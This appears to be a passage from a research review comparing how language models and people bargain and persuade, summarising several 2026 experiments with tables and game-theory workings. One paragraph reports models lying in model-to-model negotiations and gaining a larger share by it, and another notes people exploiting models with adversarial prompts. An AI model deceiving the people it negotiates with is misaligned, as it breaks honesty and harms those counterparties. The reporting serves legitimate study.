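Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The anchor *d* is the centre of the curve, *b* is half the distance the bargainer is willing to move, *a* sets how quickly the offers change, and *c* sets when. The steepest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. In a negotiation of *T* turns, the researchers define rigidity as

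$$1-\frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

A bargainer who concedes steadily has a rigidity near 0, while one who makes most concessions in a short burst and holds firm the rest of the time has a rigidity near 1. The table shows the results when the two sides could chat.

| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
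| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically split the difference, while the models' deals favoured the buyer. The model buyers anchored on $225,000, the best price a buyer could hope for, though Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to assert value. The weakness seems to have been in selling, where several models often revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

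The models also didn't adjust to bargaining power. In some versions of the negotiation, one side had a better fallback or less time pressure. With full information about the house, copies of GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and copies of GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both cases. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small ones.

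### Knowing what the other side wants

A model might give too much away because it doesn't know what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with two openly available models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. No people took part. Instead, one copy of a model sold a car to another, negotiating ten terms such as price, colour and warranty. Some copies received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller who knows that the buyer cares most about colour can give way on colour and ask for a higher price in return.

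The table gives the results for Qwen3. A score of 0 is no better than walking away, and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the list helped the buyer. The seller's score fell, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

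The models had understood the lists. They wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and halfway through a negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's main priorities was correct. Even models without a list did better than chance. But when a model made a concession, it rarely gained anything on its highest-priority terms, and the informed side tended to get the least in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred type of car or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how important price was to either side.

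Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Informed pairs failed to reach a deal more often, in 20% of negotiations instead of 13%, and their deals were no more efficient. As in the poker study by Sobotka and colleagues, the models could make estimates about their opponents but could not use them to earn more money.

More capable models don't necessarily bargain harder. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), another study without people, had models bargain over supply contracts. When the study tripled the profit margin at stake, two smaller models' deals shifted towards the buyer, while the flagship model's split stayed about the same. The paper concludes that a more capable model tends to produce a balanced deal rather than the best one for its own side.

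This mildness may be a default that instructions can change. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share.

### People and models on opposite sides

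In 2024 people could still exploit language models quite easily. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite an experiment by Schneider and others in which people bargained directly with models and exploited them through persistence and adversarial prompts (messages written to make a model misbehave). Like the cyclic attack in Go, these tactics took advantage of a weakness in the machine.

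GPT-5 was a much tougher opponent. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had it negotiate by chat with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In one test, GPT-5 was buying a property from the students, and only the price was negotiable. Over 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gain from trade. In the bicycle sale, a buyer with that share would pay about 76 dollars instead of the midpoint of 80. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students whether or not it had extra software to track the negotiation and plan each round.

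In another test, students negotiated several terms of a job offer with GPT-5, which always had the extra software. The students, who had just had a lesson on trading concessions across issues, took 53.8% of the gain in 40 negotiations, which wasn't significantly different from half.

The property sale is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose model can out-bargain people, but GPT-5 was always the buyer. The researchers didn't have students sell the same property to each other, so being the buyer may explain some of GPT-5's advantage. In the job negotiation, where the researchers assigned roles at random, GPT-5 had no advantage.

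Zhu and colleagues also studied lying in negotiations between models. An automated judge put the lie rate at about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents took a larger share, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lie rates. These figures don't show whether the same lies would work on people.

### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

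*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) compared bargaining with an AI to bargaining between people, a comparison the property sale lacked. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants exchanged offers with either another person or GPT-5.4 over how to divide 100 points. Player 1 makes the first offer. If player 2 refuses it, player 2 makes a counter-offer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a final offer. Each additional round multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

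Working backwards gives the equilibrium. In the last stage, player 1 could keep everything, which would be worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 points. In the second stage, player 2 must therefore offer 60 points to player 1, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves player 2 with 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So player 1 should open by offering 16 points to player 2 and keeping 84.

People offered each other 41.7 points on average, and GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People accepted 88.5% of opening offers from other people and 86.2% of those from GPT-5.4. Both kinds of proposer earned roughly 52 points a round from deals reached in the first stage, so GPT-5.4 did about as well as a person in the same position. It kept no memory from one round to the next, so it couldn't learn how little a particular person would accept.

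When people made the first offer, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the time (41 cases). In 40 of those cases, its counter-offer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. People often made such counter-offers too, and Fu and colleagues consider this consistent with punishing unfairness. GPT-5.4 may have learned both this behavior and its opening offer of 40 from human writing.

People offered GPT-5.4 only 38.2 points on average, which fits their readiness to take advantage of cooperative programs. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports the same tendency among human and AI players who bargained in groups. Human proposers offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents labeled "Human" and 2.4 to those labeled "AI", while AI proposers offered 3.2 and 2.6. An AI negotiator may therefore start from a worse position than a person would.

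But most commercial negotiators bargain on behalf of a firm or a person, which may make people less resistant. In one version of the Osaka experiment, points that went to GPT-5.4 could become another participant's pay. People then accepted 97.6% of its openings below 50, compared with 86.0% when its points were worth nothing to anyone. Participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to work out that GPT-5.4's points could affect someone else's pay.

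### Supply contracts and bots already in use

Fu and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people acting as retailers bargained with language models acting as suppliers. In most versions, the outcomes resembled those between people. The models obtained higher wholesale prices than human suppliers, at the retailers' expense, only when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides were limited to exchanging structured offers.

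Companies have already used bargaining bots. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart's chatbots for negotiating with suppliers, a haggling bot at the fashion retailer ASOS, and a language-model agent on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. They don't report how the people on the other side fared. A field trial would need to measure that, because a firm could save money through trades that help both sides or by getting its suppliers to accept worse terms.

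### Models as helpers and go-betweens

People can also use a model to help them bargain with other people. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested this in the chip game, with models that served one party as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, people preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but got better outcomes from the delegate, which negotiated for them.

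Yang and Nyarko tested a neutral go-between that owes duties to both sides. People first bargained with each other over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs.

GPT-4.1 left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and added other terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants rated their satisfaction with the final deal 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for people without a go-between. Some of this difference may come from the extra attention, and the researchers didn't measure what the new terms were worth.

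A habit of accommodating others does little harm in this role. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sale, telling each side the other's priorities also improved the deals overall, although sellers didn't benefit.

### Persuasion and bargaining

Language models have a much clearer advantage over people in persuasion than in bargaining. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

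Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

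AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When AI had to match human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

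Outdated models can't fully explain why AI has made smaller gains in bargaining than in persuasion. GPT-5.4 was one of the persuaders in the persuasion experiments, yet it did no better than human proposers in the Osaka game. However, neither the Osaka game nor the chip game allowed players to argue. Even in a chat about price, making many claims may achieve little if the experimenter has already told each side what the property is worth to them. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the claims could change people's opinions.

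People also have more reason to resist when bargaining than when being persuaded. People lost nothing by coming to support a policy, and donors risked at most a pound. The students selling a property knew that the buyer wanted a low price, and they could answer every argument with a counter-offer. Bargaining can also require a model to withhold information, whereas supplying more helps it persuade. The small models that revealed their lowest price in the house sale would have done better to withhold it.

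The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts at persuading the same kind of people. Zhu and colleagues measured how GPT-5 and the students split the gain. GPT-5's 60.3% would be a large advantage over expert human buyers if they would have taken only half from those students, but no advantage if they would have taken the same share. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than the persuaders they tested.

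Newer models seem to be turning some of their general ability into bargaining gains, as GPT-5 did in the property sale, but those gains are less consistent than their success at persuasion. Bargaining gains could also last longer than the effects of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who accepts a bad contract may also regret it by then, but will usually still be bound by it.
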